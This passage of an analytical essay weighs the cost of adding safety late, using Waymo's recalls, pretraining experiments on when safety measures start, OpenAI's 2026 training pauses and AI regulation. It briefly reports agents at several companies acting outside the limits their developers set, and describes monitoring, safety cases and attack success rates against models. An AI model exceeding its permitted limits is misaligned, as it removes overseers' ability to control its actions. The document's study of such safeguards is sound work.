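Any developer planning a freeway service would also anticipate roadworks as a hazard. A closed-track test with cones and a ramp-closure sign could reproduce parts of the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents. It would be harder to cover the many ways crews close a road, especially when the car is also reacting to other hazards. A feasible test would therefore probably have exposed some weakness before November 2025, but perhaps not every one that appeared later.

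Waymo has less excuse for the incidents of October and November 2026. By then it had recordings from 13 cars, a recall and a specific list of improvements to check. It could have replayed those events with different cones, vehicles and lane layouts before returning to freeways in June. It probably did some of this, but outsiders can't tell how much because the test results are private. If Waymo left such checks until after service resumed, it deferred assurance for a second deployment.

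A collision in May 2026 revealed the hand-signal fault. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The software had stopped applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Engineers could have tested this by driving a van between a car and a person holding up a hand. They could have anticipated both this fault and Cruise's dragging accident by asking what the car would do if it lost track of a person it had just seen.

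Waymo also recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and still not stop. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous too, so this may have been a deliberate compromise. If so, the cars would have passed verification, and only validation could have helped.

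No test in 2019 could have shown that Hardware 3 was good enough, because the software it would have to run did not exist. Tesla could have avoided the problem by promising less or by making the computer easier to replace.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, is more forgiving of Waymo's faults. He argues that driving is partly social, and that a robotaxi company will have to solve endless unwritten situations as they come up. This is persuasive for some situations, since a person new to California may also be puzzled by a police car weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. But one of Hogan's examples, a car losing sight of the person directing traffic, is easy to describe and test in advance. The police manoeuvre is also a regular practice in California, and Waymo could have asked the Highway Patrol to stage it.

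### Do remote updates make late repair cheap?

The best argument for repairing driverless cars after they enter service is that distributing a software fix costs almost nothing compared with replacing computers in millions of private cars. Waymo installed the school-bus hotfix across its fleet in 12 days and the June freeway update in 13. Because it owns the cars, it had no other owners to notify and no dealers to pay. American makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo also didn't need a regulator to approve the hotfix before release.

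Waymo told Engadget that its latest recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology as it moves into harder driving conditions (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). That is partly true, since many carmakers would be glad to finish repairs before starting the recall paperwork, and Waymo's low injury rate suggests that these faults have not made its service dangerous overall.

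Besides distributing a repair, however, the company has to find the cause, build a remedy and show that it works. The hand-signal update was easy to send to the cars, but it took about six months from the collision to completion. Repairs can also fail. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of curing a problem, the company will pay for two attempts on average, and the public remains at risk between them. Further incidents followed Waymo's early measures on school buses and freeway closures. The same may be true of flooding. Waymo had given all affected cars an interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA, but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

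That interim update consisted of new maps and tighter weather limits, which reduced Waymo's service. Waymo also lost its freeway service for 37 days in May and June, and has now lost it again with no date for its return. The low cost of a final update is a poor guide to the cost of the lost service in the weeks before it.

Remote updates can introduce faults as well as fix them. Waymo introduced the school-bus behaviour in an ordinary release, which reached the fleet through the same system that later delivered the fix. Waymo can limit the spread of faults by sending each release to a few cars first, as it did with the hotfix, but a fault that occurs only beside a school bus may take weeks to appear in a small group.

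Who bears these costs depends partly on who owns the cars. Waymo loses fares when it takes its cars off the freeway, which gives it a reason to get the next repair right. Tesla sold its cars and kept the money, so its customers have borne most of the cost of waiting. Tesla will bear more of that cost only if it carries out the retrofits, gives refunds or loses in court.

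## Is safety harder to add to an AI model or agent late?

Nobody builds the same driverless car twice to compare early and late safety work, but researchers can do something similar with small language models. They can train several copies from scratch on similar text, start safety measures at a different point in each, and then attack every copy in the same way. These experiments measure how well the safety measures work, not what they cost, but they are relevant to the cost of delay because a developer whose late measures work badly has to pay for additional protections.

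### How a model gets its safety training

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. This gives it most of its knowledge, but the base model will continue harmful text as readily as harmless text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards or penalizes the model's responses. Developers also use RL to train agents to carry out long tasks with software tools.

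Even careful companies do most of their safety training after pretraining, for good reasons. A developer can revise this training when users find a new kind of misuse, without repeating pretraining. The developer has to choose any measures built into pretraining before anyone has used the model.

But later safety training may not go very deep. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite evidence that it often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and that further training on harmless data can weaken it. A bank that trains a model on its own customer-service records might therefore make the model less cautious without meaning to.

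### An experiment on start times

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety measures after 0, 20 or 60 percent of those tokens. Another model, labelled 100 percent, completed pretraining on safe text without the measures.

The researchers had another model rewrite harmful passages to keep the information but explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into examples of a request followed by a refusal. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag wherever a passage was dangerous. They left the tags out for a second set of models.

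The tags enable a different way of generating text, called SafeBeam. Ordinary generation picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely tokens. SafeBeam develops several candidate continuations at once and drops those in which the model gives the warning tag a high probability.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. The researchers tested the base models, then tested them again after standard instruction training and once more after further training on school maths problems. The instruction training included some safety examples for every model. The maths problems contain nothing harmful, so any loss of safety at that stage is a side effect. The table shows which start times gave the lowest attack success rates.

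| Test | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attacks optimised by software | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

No single start time was best. A developer using ordinary generation would do well to start partway through training. Under ordinary generation, the model that saw only safe text did worst among the base models. A developer using SafeBeam should usually start at the beginning, but this advice does not hold for optimised attacks, in which software searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model comply.

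According to the paper's abstract, the best range for ordinary generation is 20 to 60 percent, and the benefits are clearest after harmless further training. But the results after such training favour starting at 0 or 20 percent. The case for waiting until 60 percent is therefore weak for a model that customers will train further, which is a common commercial use.

Starting early didn't make the models less capable. Sam and colleagues ran seven standard tests. The table shows the average and the two tests with the clearest trend.

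| Measures begin after | Average of seven tests | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 36.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

The general knowledge test accounts for most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Sam and colleagues attribute the gap to the good quality of the rewritten text. The models that started early may also have kept facts that were missing from the safe-only model's training data. All four models are weak, however. On another test, made up of common-sense questions with five possible answers, they scored between 19.7 and 22.9 percent, about the same as guessing.

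Starting safety work early also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary generation. With SafeBeam, these models refused a few more harmless requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful. At least for models of this size, the results give little support to a company's worry that early safety work will produce a duller or more timid product.

### What "late" meant in the experiment

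Before the safety measures began, the models were trained only on text from which the researchers had removed harmful material. The model whose safety measures started at 60 percent of training had by then been trained on 360 billion tokens of this filtered text. Sam and colleagues didn't test the case of a company that neglects safety and catches up later, whose model would have been exposed to harmful text for most of its training. Their result is about the order in which a careful developer should introduce material, and it isn't evidence that safety can wait.

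The start time also changes how much safety data a model trains on. The measures cover all 600 billion tokens if they start immediately, 480 billion if they start at 20 percent, and 240 billion if they start at 60 percent. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that more wasn't consistently better, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. They are right, but this doesn't isolate timing, because too much of a measure might do harm whenever it starts. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same 240 billion tokens of safety measures, placed at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

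The repeated tests seem to capture the randomness in generating answers but not the variation from retraining each model, so some of the differences between neighbouring start times could be due to chance.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that waiting may help because a model forms more robust habits of refusal once it has learned language and general facts. By contrast, they hypothesize that the warning tag works better the longer a model has trained with it. This second hypothesis fits another of their findings. A simple classifier used to separate safe from harmful passages by the model's internal activity worked best on models that had seen the tags from the start.

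### Built in or added afterwards

Two papers from 2025 compare safety built into pretraining with safety added later, and both favour building it in. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues introduced the measures that Sam and colleagues later used. They reported that 8.4 percent of attacks succeeded on standard safety tests, against 38.8 percent for a model with ordinary pretraining, with no loss of general ability. The study of start times shares all five of its authors with this paper, so the two aren't independent.

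In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models that knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. The paper reports that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining, and that filtering caused no observed harm to unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

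The safe-only model of Sam and colleagues resembles the filtering approach, and it did worst among their base models. This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' findings because the two papers tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore specific missing knowledge, while Sam and colleagues counted how often a model went along with a harmful request. A model that knows little about a danger may still try to answer a question about it.

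Early measures matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download and retrain. Waymo can update its whole fleet within two weeks, but a developer can't update copies of a model on other people's computers. If the developer leaves safety work until after publication, it may be impossible to apply it to copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter for models released this way.

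A company that keeps its model on its own servers can replace it, at a cost that depends on how much training it has to repeat. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing safer data costs 1 and pretraining costs 100. Using the safer data from the start adds 1 to the cost. Switching to it after pretraining adds 101, because the company must prepare the data and train again. If the company had saved a copy of the model 60 percent of the way through pretraining, and the text up to that point had been safe, it could resume from there for 41. The 101-fold increase is about the size of Boehm's hundredfold ratio, the most famous form of the delayed issue effect.

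Hardly any company would repeat pretraining just to add a better filter, though. Developers train new models often, so they can add the filter in the next pretraining run without the extra cost, and give the current model more safety training in the meantime. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI hopes to do further RL training on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, the release it shelved. The main downside of postponing a pretraining measure is then that users have weaker protection until the next model arrives.

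All these experiments used small models. Nobody has shown that the best start time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters is also best for one with hundreds of billions, the size of some of the largest open models. A larger model might learn the safety lessons more thoroughly, or learn from other text what a filter had removed. Pretraining a frontier model four times to find out would be very expensive. The models in these experiments also only wrote text, whereas the most costly safety work of 2026 concerned agents.

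### Safeguards added while agents were in use

An agent is a model with tools and permissions, so part of its safety lies in the systems around it. Developers can change those systems without retraining the model, which should make safety easier to add late. But an agent that uses real tools during RL training can affect other people's computers before its developer has sold it, whereas a driverless car in simulation can't hit anyone. A safety check completed just before launch may therefore be late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

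In 2026, agents at several companies acted outside the limits their developers had set. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards while its agents were already in use, and it described the costs more fully than most companies do. The main account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The table adds the pause in September and a judgement of which costs earlier work might have avoided.

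| Cost | What is public | Might earlier work have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Partly, if engineers could have done the work alongside training |
| Hold on the largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Partly, though OpenAI also wanted more evidence about the models' behaviour |
| Research workloads stopped until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems | "A significant number" still stopped in August | Probably, for those that could have started on such systems |
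| Monitoring | About 20% of the computing monitored | No, because this cost recurs whenever monitoring begins |
| Second pause, in September | 11 days | Unclear |

OpenAI gave the date of the August restart in a later post, *Path to Astra* (2026). It said the new security standards had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost. Smaller training runs continued during the hold, so the company's computers weren't all idle.

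The only dollar figure is an outside estimate, and it covers only the computing used to investigate the July incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on that computing. Forlini also reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

The 20 percent applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI said that the share varies a lot between kinds of work. It also doesn't measure any extra cost of starting late. If a company monitors work that uses $100 million of computing a year, monitoring adds $20 million a year whenever it starts. A company that starts six months late saves $10 million, which gives it a reason to delay.

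Moving existing workloads is better evidence that late safety work takes more effort. OpenAI stopped some research as soon as it learned of the July incident, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. Some could restart quickly under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The problem resembles the design faults that make late repairs expensive in conventional software, because OpenAI had built each workload around the old arrangements. It would not have had to move them if it had set the higher standard before building them.

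OpenAI would also have had to know what standard to set. It concluded only on 7 August that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it reserved its strictest requirements for Astra and other cyber work. Applying them to the much weaker models of 2023 would have slowed years of research for little benefit. The best time to introduce them was presumably somewhat before the models became able to cause serious harm, but that point is much easier to identify afterwards.

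Part of the work looks like deferred assurance. Before August, OpenAI monitored the internal use and RL training that it considered riskiest, but not every model that used tools. In August it extended monitoring to all RL training and tool-using evaluations of models at or above a certain capability. The company therefore already had some form of the method and had chosen to apply it narrowly. It may have wanted to save computing power, or it may have misjudged where the risk lay. Its post doesn't explain why, so this isn't proof of commercial pressure.

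OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the incident had made the work more urgent. Both could be true, since a company may plan an improvement for months and hurry only after something goes wrong. Internal schedules would show how much of the work OpenAI had planned before July.

### The second pause

The August safeguards did not prevent another incident, which led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

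During those 11 days, OpenAI used its own agents to search for weaknesses in its research systems. They found some previously unknown ones, including faults in open-source software that other organisations also use, and OpenAI repaired its systems and notified the maintainers. The search was valuable, and OpenAI might have been able to do it before September, since its August post described continuous testing of this sort and the company therefore already had the method. But more capable agents may find faults that earlier agents would have missed, and a company can never be sure that it has found them all.

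The two pauses add up to 25 days, about 7 percent of a year, although they covered different work. As with Waymo's repairs, the effort spent on the first remedy was a poor estimate of the total effort.

### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into service. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using them earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

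Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This could counter the usual incentive to keep a run on schedule. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and a veto may be a weak safeguard if the bonus of the person holding it depends on the next release.

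The proposal partly answers a criticism that safety engineers had already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers borrowed the safety case from older industries but left out much of what makes it useful. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests haven't revealed a problem. Feakins et al. point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument.

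Starting the safety case during RL training is better than starting it at release, but RL comes after pretraining. OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage like this, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous material in the pretraining data, the safety case for RL has to cover a model already trained on it.

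A safety case can also become mere paperwork. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should focus on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. That seems right in principle, but it depends on developers starting the safety case while they can still change the design. When a training run is half finished and has cost a lot of money, its managers have a strong reason to write an argument that lets it continue.

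OpenAI had earlier proposed safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced them, demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases but did not say whether by days or months.

Outsiders should be able to check some of this. OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could reveal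 internal records like those that made the evidence against Boeing so strong.

### Anthropic's pauses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic, the company's guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These measures, whose cost Anthropic has not published, were narrower than OpenAI's but also interrupted work already under way.

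Anthropic later delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, the six weeks don't count as a loss from late repair and are closer to the loss from a delayed launch in the earlier model of postponement. The delay was also longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined, although a pause during training may be more disruptive than a late start.

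### Why these costs don't give a multiplier

Neither company has published what the same safeguards would have cost earlier, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of late to early cost. OpenAI also hasn't published the full cost of adding them late.

Even with complete accounts, the answer would depend on which costs were counted. Suppose building a set of safeguards costs $50 million whenever a company does it. Doing it late adds $20 million to move existing work and $30 million for a pause in training, so the late total is $100 million and the multiplier is 2. But if building the safeguards early would also have delayed training, at the same $30 million cost, the early total is $80 million and the multiplier is 1.25. A comparison that counts the pause as a cost of late work should also count any pause that early work would have caused.

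OpenAI's description of its losses also needs some caution, because the company had a reason to stress them. An InfoCom article about OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards reports that the company said its pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI argued that such standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, and a large loss strengthens that argument.

OpenAI may already have the data for a rough estimate of how much more work it takes to add safeguards late. It has moved old workloads to the new security standard and presumably builds new ones to that standard from the start. If moving a workload takes 60 hours of engineering and building the same safeguards into a similar new one takes 20, the multiplier for that part of the work is 3. The old workloads might be harder for reasons other than timing, as with faults that engineers find late in ordinary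 software. But the comparison would need only the company's time records, and other developers could use it to estimate how much engineering time they would save by setting the standard before they build.

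## Which rules and incentives bring safety work forward?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and add safeguards. A driverless taxi company usually has less freedom, because regulators can require evidence before the first sale, each time the company widens its service, or after something goes wrong. Many places require evidence at more than one of these stages, but the British, Californian and American federal systems emphasize different ones.

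| When evidence is due | What the company must show | When it pays | Burden on small firms | Effect on launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale (Britain) | The car drives safely and legally in stated places | Before it earns any fares | Heavy, because they have no other income | Delays it |
| At each widening (California) | An updated safety case and more test miles | In instalments, partly out of fares | Lighter after the first permit | Delays each expansion |
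| After harm (US recalls) | It has found and repaired the defect | After launch, if a fault appears | Light at first, possibly ruinous later | Little or none |

### Britain's test before sale

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances named in the authorisation. A company of good repute and financial standing must take responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. A changed authorisation has to meet the same test as a new one, so a company that wants to add motorways must show that its car can handle them. The company can't yet sell driverless rides, so its investors have to pay for this work, which is easier for Waymo's parent company than for a start-up's backers.

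No company has such an authorisation yet. The Act bars ministers from granting one until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the statement in 2027. So far the delay has come from writing the principles, before any company has had to be assessed against them.

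The government proposes to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It replies to people who wanted a higher standard in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, saying that nobody has defined a measurable one and that requiring it would delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay is the same as in the RAND model of early deployment, and it holds only if the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace.

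To apply the standard, officials would look at behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The department assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. I'm not sure that follows. An examiner can learn a lot from a short drive with a human candidate because a person who handles one junction well can usually handle a similar one, whereas learned systems fail in less familiar ways.

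The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists the ten draft principles, which include obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and following instructions from emergency services. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 involved closed lanes and police hand signals. An examiner might have caught the faults before launch by staging those situations, but not by only confirming that the company had a policy on them.

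Since 15 May 2026, companies in Britain have been able to apply under a temporary scheme for permits to run trial passenger services without a driver. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, an applicant also needs a special order for the vehicle and, in London, the consent of the city's transport authority. Uber and the British developer Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service on 3 September under an older private-hire licence, which requires a human in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator in London had by then completed even the first stage of the new permit.

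Popa attributes the driver's presence to the law rather than the technology, but the companies chose their licence and may have wanted a driver aboard anyway. Either way, London passengers got an automated service without anyone having to show that removing the driver was safe.

### California's test at each widening

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. Before a company applies to deploy commercially, it must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also prepare a safety case.

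To widen its permit later, the company must update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. The list of changes that count as widening, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, includes:

- a new area or kind of road
- a new vehicle model
- different operating hours
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather

A company can use fares from one district to pay for safety assurance in the next, with each check completed before the public faces the risk it covers.

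Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without a crash establish with 95 percent confidence only that the car has fewer than about 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so a car 30 times worse could pass. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours, while a start-up with five cars, each driving eight hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would need 50 days. The requirement therefore delays the small firm more, and the regulator learns little from it about either company. The regulator does, however, also receive reports of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars.

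California regulators rely mostly on the company's safety case. The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used. After comments from the industry, the department decided to require a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, but not all of the evidence. Officials may consult outside experts, but the $3,275 application fee would pay for only a few days of a specialist's time.

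California doesn't require approval for ordinary software updates, and one of these introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. Requiring approval for every release would also delay repairs. The department can take 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, or about twelve weeks in total, whereas Waymo distributed its school-bus repair in 12 days. A workable compromise might allow urgent repairs immediately and require evidence beforehand only when a release changes how the car predicts or plans, but someone would have to decide which releases do that.

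An early rule can set the wrong test for safety, as one did in California. The state used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode, even when the driver was only being cautious. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to intervene less. The state dropped these reports in 2026 because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks about system failures instead.

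It is unclear whether California's permits protect established companies. In 2025, 31 manufacturers were testing with drivers in the state, six could test without them and three could deploy, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025). But the same pattern would appear if the permits were free and driverless cars were simply hard to build. Robotaxi companies also need a separate permit from the state's utilities regulator, and the extra paperwork is relatively more expensive for a small firm.

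### American recalls

In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars to federal standards that don't test how well software drives, and the government relies on recalls if a defect appears later. This system costs a new company almost nothing at the start and doesn't delay safe cars, but it also allows unsafe cars on the road until someone notices the defect.

The prospect of a recall makes postponing safety work less attractive, since a company can't ignore a fault once it is known. But as in the postponement model, the company pays only if the fault appears, and a software recall may cost it little.

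California's new rules add a stronger penalty by allowing the state to immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall for its driving system. This gives companies a reason to repair defects quickly, but also to avoid declaring them until the repair is finished. Federal rules require a maker to report a defect within five working days of deciding that it exists, but the maker has considerable control over when it decides. Waymo had finished its school-bus repair before it filed the recall, so there would have been no unrepaired cars for California to suspend under this rule.

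Penalties after harm are also effective only if regulators impose them. An undated paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee counts only two state actions against manufacturers since California began authorising driverless cars. One was against Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Federal investigators traced the crash to rounding errors that shut down the driving system 2.5 seconds before impact. The freeway ban of November 2026 suggests that California has since become more willing to act.

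A federal requirement for makers of driverless cars to prepare a safety case is still only a proposal, contained in a House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. International rules could also lead to such a requirement. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is based on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel text is open to the United States, but each country would have to put it into effect through its own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

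### When the standards aren't ready

The UN faced the same shortage of tests as California when it drafted its rules. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). This approach lets regulators act before researchers have agreed on a test, but two regulators reading the same safety case could reach different conclusions.

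The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The duties require providers to manage risks, keep technical records and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Driverless cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. An amending law moved the first date back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026).

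Unfinished technical standards were a main reason for the delay to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act sets out what a provider must achieve, and the standards are meant to specify how to show it. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, a company would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a hiring tool, and an inspector might disagree. That is a bigger problem for a small company, because a large one can afford lawyers to argue its case.

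Here a lack of assurance research and standards delayed the law, so the law can't bring forward the assurance work that companies would do under it. Starting on time would probably have produced a lot of paperwork of uncertain value. But postponement may discourage companies from preparing early. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and their rivals may conclude that the next deadline will move too. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a company planning to launch around the deadline has a reason to launch just before it.

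Evidence from medical devices suggests that clear guidance matters a great deal. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) used US Food and Drug Administration records to compare the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with those that followed. The first companies waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer, which implies roughly 28 months against 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

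Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty, so the difficulty of judging new technology does not seem to explain why pioneers waited longer. Approval times fell meaningfully once the agency had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are less able to afford the wait.

This complicates the objection that approval protects incumbents. The first company to seek approval has to teach the regulator, and later applicants benefit. Approval can therefore put the leader at a disadvantage, though it may still favour large companies over small ones. Publishing a good test seems to help everybody, which is another argument for funding assurance research early. However, Stern measured how long reviews took, not whether companies did their safety work sooner or made safer devices.

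### Audits and promises for frontier models

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for frontier AI, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. American lawmakers have so far preferred to check how developers manage risk rather than require models to pass a test before release.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under a law known as SB 315. If a developer releases a model every three months, each audit covers four models, and people may have been using the oldest for most of the year by the time the auditor reports. The audit can still bring safety work forward if the auditor asks for dated proof that the developer finished its tests before each release. Managers who expect this check have a reason not to leave the tests until after release. They would have no such reason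 if the auditor looked only at the developer's present procedures.

Audits also need auditors who know what to look for. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed, one setting rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors and the other creating a process for designating qualified assessors (Lehane, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran the evaluation it promised, but it is harder to determine whether that evaluation would have revealed a dangerous model, and registering auditors does not solve that problem.

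OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules limited to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. This would spare start-ups, and Lehane warns against entrenching incumbents. But OpenAI is one of those laboratories, and if the rules resemble what it already does, complying will cost it less than it will cost a smaller developer about to cross the threshold. That is a reason to ask who drafted the tests, though not to reject the rules.

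On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that violates it may suffer some damage to its reputation, but Anthropic had already dropped a public pledge to pause, citing competition as a reason. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the Accord would help more if the companies could see whether their rivals were complying.

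### Liability can push in either direction

The best evidence on how liability changes what companies do comes from medical devices, and the results depend a lot on who is liable.

Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek were failing, and the company went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied an inexpensive plastic used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly.

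DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, and its sales to implant makers were tiny, so it had good reason to leave the market. Companies that design the product can do more to make it safer. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that American state laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with less patenting of medical devices, which suggests that doctors who fear being sued want better equipment.

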